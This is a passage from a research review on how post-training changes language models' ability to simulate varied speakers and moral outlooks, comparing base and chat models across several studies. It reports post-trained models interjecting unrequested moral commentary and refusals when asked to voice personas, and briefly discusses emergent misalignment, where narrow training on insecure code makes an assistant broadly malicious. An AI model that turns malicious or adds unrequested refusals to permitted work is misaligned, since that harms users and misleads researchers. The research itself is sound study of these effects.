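| Gemma 3 12B | 1.50 | 4.10 | 42.1% | 40.4% | 0.015 | 0.223 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.74 | 4.35 | 41.1% | 40.6% | 0.020 | 0.191 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.57 | 1.76 | 41.6% | 39.4% | 0.012 | 0.024 |

A loss of 1.50 corresponds to a typical probability of about 22% for the person's real answer, and a loss of 4.10 to less than 2%. But the post-trained Gemma gave the right answer nearly as often as the base model did. It seems to have used the earlier answers about as well but assigned almost no probability to any answer other than the one it predicted. Llama 3.1 changed much less, so the size of the effect depends on how the developer post-trained the model.

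Across the collection, post-trained models did significantly worse than their base versions in 35 of 76 accuracy comparisons and significantly better in 7, two of which involved people's preferences between chatbot replies. When Sorensen and colleagues gave the same models examples of ordinary tasks with one right answer, post-training raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. So post-trained models can still learn from examples, but they do worse when the examples show which of many possible speakers is answering. The researchers tried three prompt layouts on each post-trained model and kept the best, which makes an unsuitable format a less likely explanation for the lower accuracy.

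They suggest that post-training may give models expectations too strong for a few examples to override, or may train them too heavily on tasks with a single correct answer. They did not test these explanations, but they showed that further training need not narrow a model's range of answers. Their method trains a base model on sequences of one person's answers, with the person and task varying between sequences. On new tasks that involved matching a distribution of answers, the resulting models came closer than the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, did equally well in 10, and did worse in one.

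In another run, models that already had ordinary post-training received the same training. Their average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target distributions fell from 0.228 to 0.069. The average for base models was 0.083. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the 2024 comparison, which used the square root of this divergence. Either ordinary post-training had left the range of answers in the network, or the models could relearn it from about 39,000 sequences. Either way, a post-trained model's failure to express an outlook is poor evidence that the base model lacked it.

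### Personas that the Assistant interrupts

Another problem with identity labels is that a post-trained model may comment on the speaker instead of speaking as them. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, measured how often this happens in six pairs of Gemma 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Mixtral models. Each prompt gave a speaker's group and their attitude to a group (liking, dislike or neither), such as "I am a Republican. I dislike Democrats", and stopped where the speaker would give an opinion. Each model completed 450 prompts, and GPT-4o classified the 5,400 completions.

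Given the same unfinished sentence, base models moralised about the stated attitude in about 1% of completions, and post-trained models did so in about 40%. Two-thirds of the post-trained completions included remarks from an AI assistant. Asking the models not to editorialise or respond as an assistant cut those remarks to almost a quarter, but the models also refused more often.

Even with that instruction, the post-trained models' opinions matched the attitude in the prompt about twenty percentage points less often than the base models' did, which matched it nearly 80% of the time. A third of the prompts asked for dislike, and about a third of the base completions were negative, but only 9% of the post-trained ones were. When the speaker liked the group, the two kinds of model behaved much alike, so post-training narrowed the range mostly by removing hostile speakers. The difference in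 how often opinions matched the prompt also depended on the subject. It was almost zero for political parties but among the largest for people's favourite colours, which are hardly a sensitive topic.

Lyman and colleagues then repeated Argyle and colleagues' word-list study with profiles of 1,322 survey respondents, leaving out one pair of models that could not do the task. Refusals almost disappeared. The post-trained models used fewer negative and extreme words about the parties than people did. People and base models both described Republicans more harshly than Democrats, and post-training greatly reduced that difference. But the post-trained models' lists usually revealed the writer's party more clearly than the base models' did, which brought them closer to the human lists on this measure. The two kinds of model received slightly different prompts, which may explain some of this. Still,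 post-training can make a label more effective while restricting what the labelled speaker says.

### Care and fairness under two hundred personas

The best-known evidence that post-trained models have a fixed moral outlook comes from Lee, Lee and Cho (2026), *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, which also circulated as *When Prompting Fails to Sway*. The researchers gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a values questionnaire to seven chat models from the Claude 3, GPT and Llama 3 families. Each model answered each questionnaire as 200 personas, which the researchers generated by choosing at random from lists of countries, religions, occupations, income levels and other traits. One persona was a divorced Muslim farm manager, born in Macao and living in Italy, with a top income and only early childhood education. The researchers repeated the procedure with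 two more sets of 200 personas.

On average, about 60% of a model's answers to an item fell on one option. The researchers define an inertia index for each moral foundation $d$ as

$$I(d)=1-\frac{H(p_d)}{\log_2 6}$$

where $p_d$ is the distribution of answers over the six options and $H$ is its entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers spread. The index is 0 if the personas use all six options equally and 1 if they all give the same answer. An even split between two options would score 0.61. The researchers also measured the divergence between a model's answers with personas and its answers without one. The table gives averages over the seven models.

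| Foundation | Inertia index | Divergence from answers without a persona | Answers on the two most common options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.499 | 0.288 | 90.6% |
| Care | 0.460 | 0.285 | 88.5% |
| Loyalty | 0.201 | 0.470 | 68.1% |
| Authority | 0.186 | 0.476 | 66.0% |
| Sanctity | 0.166 | 0.432 | 61.9% |

All seven models moved less on care and fairness than on the other three foundations. Lee and colleagues attribute this to preferences built in by pretraining data and reinforced by post-training, and they compare it to the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues measured.

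However, people also varied least on care and fairness in the human samples that Park and colleagues used. Liberals and conservatives differed by 0.45 points on care, 0.60 on fairness, and between 0.93 and 1.44 on the other three foundations. A model that imitated every persona perfectly would probably show the same pattern. The researchers had no human answers for matching personas, so they could not tell whether a model was ignoring the speaker or had learned what most speakers share.

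Two of their checks are also weaker than they look. The three sets of personas produced average answers that correlated at about 0.99, which the researchers take as a sign of an intrinsic bias. But the averages of any two random samples of 200 people would also be very similar, however much the individuals disagreed. The researchers also shuffled the order of the questionnaire items for 60 personas and report a correlation of 0.77 with the original results, but the five foundation scores they list correlate at only about 0.49. Care fell from 0.60 above the model's average rating to 0.14 above it, and fairness rose from 0.29 below the average to 0.04 above it. Some of the apparent outlook therefore came from the order of the questions.

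The same study also gives good evidence that personas can change the values models express. In a separate analysis of three models, the average score for tradition, on a scale of 1 to 6, was 2.48 for personas with no religion and 4.32 for Orthodox ones. Religion had a large effect on tradition (a Cohen's d of 1.42) and a small one on universalism (0.32), the value closest to care and fairness. Lee and colleagues caution that the models may be reproducing a stereotype of Orthodox believers. They gave no persona a political identity, so they did not directly test labels such as "a conservative".

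### Twenty-six traits and one verdict

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, did include politics. They gave eight post-trained models 1,144 personas with 26 traits each, from age and political ideology to hobbies and physical appearance. The models rated 131 moral scenarios on a five-point scale. For each scenario $q$, the researchers calculated the number of options that the personas effectively used:

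$$E_q=\frac{1}{\sum_{c} p_{q,c}^{2}}$$

Here $p_{q,c}$ is the share of personas who chose option $c$. The result is 1 if every persona chooses the same option and 2 if they split evenly between two options. The average across scenarios ranged from 1.20 for Qwen3 4B to 4.27 for a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training on literary characters. Qwen3 4B gave every persona the same verdict on 17 of the 131 scenarios.

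Political ideology explained between 0.2% and 0.5% of the variation in moral ratings, about what chance would produce. If the personas had five possible ideologies and answered at random, ideology would explain about 0.35% on average (4 divided by 1,143). The literary version of Llama used nearly the whole scale, but its ratings were no more closely tied to politics than the other models'. Its variety may therefore come mostly from random sampling rather than from different outlooks, so a wide spread of answers shouldn't be treated as proof that a model represents many speakers.

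The researchers call the failure of different personas to produce a varied population "persona collapse". Their best evidence comes from a personality questionnaire that 2,058 Americans had also answered. Most models' simulated populations clustered more tightly than the human one. The models that followed their instructions most faithfully also exaggerated them. When the prompt assigned a high or a low level of a trait, the two groups' average scores were more than six standard deviations apart, while differences between human groups are usually below half a standard deviation.

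Xiao and colleagues had no human answers to the moral scenarios, so their evidence that the moral verdicts vary too little is weaker. They also tested no base models, so they say they can't attribute the collapse to post-training. In their view, a base model would be a poor comparison anyway, because it can't reliably follow an instruction to play a persona. *Spectrum Tuning* avoids that difficulty by showing the model a person's earlier answers.

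### Personas that do move verdicts

Other studies have found that political personas strongly affect chat models' moral choices. *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested models on dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups of people. The models' decisions varied substantially with the persona and shifted more than human decisions do. The persona's politics had the greatest influence on the direction and size of the shift. Research from July 2026 found that one model's rating of how wrong it is to break the law varied by 21.7 points across assigned roles. Obeying the law falls largely under the moral foundation of authority, on which Lee and colleagues' models also shifted fairly easily.

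Part of the conflict with the fixed-outlook results comes from how the effect is measured. If ideology explains 0.5% of the variation in ratings, and half the personas are liberal and half conservative, the two groups differ by about 0.14 standard deviations on a typical scenario. That difference is almost invisible in any one rating, but if it always went in the same direction, it would produce a clear gap between the group averages over 131 scenarios and a thousand personas. Xiao and colleagues took their scenarios from the dataset behind *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, in which GPT-4o's average verdicts did differ with the persona's politics.

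The prompts also matter. Politics is only one of many clues in a persona with 26 traits, but it can be the most prominent clue in a short persona. Post-trained models may respond strongly to whichever trait a prompt emphasises and neglect the rest. That would explain both the exaggerated personalities and the missing political differences in Xiao and colleagues' results. It also fits Kang and colleagues' travel conversations, in which post-trained models brought up far more of a speaker's private wishes than people do.

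The measured effect of a persona also depends on the act being judged. Suppose the Assistant calls leaving the family shop wrong with probability 0.5 and emptying its till wrong with probability 0.98, and that a careers-blogger persona divides the odds of "wrong" by 8 in both cases. The probabilities fall to 0.11 for leaving the shop and 0.86 for emptying the till. If the researcher records only the most probable answer, the first verdict becomes "not wrong" and the second stays "wrong". Studies that use different acts could therefore report a strong effect or almost none, even though the persona changed the odds by the same factor. Existing tests differ in how contested their questions are. The Moral Machine asks which of two groups should die, which few people have a settled answer to, while the Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks whether it is bad to hurt a defenceless animal.

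### Fewer values in the reasons

Even when a chat model's verdict matches people's, its reasons may be less varied than theirs. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared the values that models and people mention when they explain their judgments of everyday dilemmas. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the mentions in the models' explanations and 35.2% of those in people's. The models' verdicts matched people's well only on dilemmas where people largely agreed with one another.

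The comparison is between a crowd and a few post-trained speakers. One advice columnist explaining a thousand verdicts would also draw on fewer values than a thousand different readers. The result shows that the Assistant is a poor substitute for a population, but not that the network has lost the other values. Showing that loss would require testing many different speakers in the prompt and comparing the results with those from a base version of the same model.

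### Training on insecure code

Emergent misalignment, in which an assistant becomes broadly malicious after narrow training on insecure code, is an extreme case of post-training changing the default speaker. Marks and colleagues argue that someone who secretly plants flaws in code is probably malicious in other ways, so the training gives more weight to malicious characters. If so, the model keeps its other characters, and a prompt that clearly establishes a kind speaker should still produce a kind speaker's answers.

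Costa and Vicente instead argue from their questionnaire experiment that the training damages the model's ability to keep its characters consistent and distinct. If they are right, a kind speaker's answers should become less stable too, even if the speaker doesn't become malicious. The training might both make a model favour a bad character by default and make it play every other character less reliably.

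All four models had gone through post-training before the experiment, so the results can't show how training on insecure code would affect a base model. Because a base model has no Assistant character to change, the same training might only make malicious programmers more probable in documents that contain code, and not affect the moral judgments the model produces when it writes a parish newsletter.

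### What carries back to base models

Each matched pair includes a base model, so these comparisons also provide direct evidence about base models. Three base models estimated how likely a particular person was to give each answer on the World Values Survey, and their confidence was within one to two percentage points of their accuracy. This is some of the better evidence that base models can infer a speaker's values from context and stay suitably uncertain about what they can't infer. The models could still lean slightly towards one outlook, because the researchers did not check whether the errors for different speakers went in the same direction.

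Results from chat models alone support some conclusions about base models better than others. If a chat model gives different verdicts as a liberal and as a conservative, it most likely learned the difference from pretraining text. So the change is reasonable evidence that the base model had learned something about both outlooks. But it is weak evidence of how much weight each outlook had in the base model, or of whether a two-word label would have brought it out. He et al. found that political labels affected the tone of tweets written by most instruction-tuned models but had almost no visible effect on the tone of base models' tweets.

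If a chat model's moral judgment stays the same when the named speaker changes, that is very weak evidence that its base model would behave the same way. Post-training adds refusals and moral commentary, concentrates probability on one answer, and makes the Assistant the default speaker. Any of these could keep the chat model's judgment fixed even if the base model had learned many others. The low inertia of loyalty and authority in chat models can't be assumed for base models either, because their personas might vary more or less on those foundations. A chat model's default politics are also a poor guide to its base model's. In OpinionQA, the post-trained models best matched liberal, educated and wealthier people, while the base models best matched other groups.

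Lu and colleagues found that steering base models along the Assistant axis made them write as consultants and therapists, and in the Llama 2 experiment, examples in the prompt alone made a base model's answers more consistent. A base model can therefore already write as something like the Assistant, and some of the narrowness of chat models may come from that character. To measure how much, a researcher could have a base model continue a long transcript of a helpful assistant answering moral questions, then compare its verdicts with those of the post-trained version. Any narrowing that appeared in the base model's verdicts would come from the choice of speaker, and the rest would come from changes that post-training made to the network.
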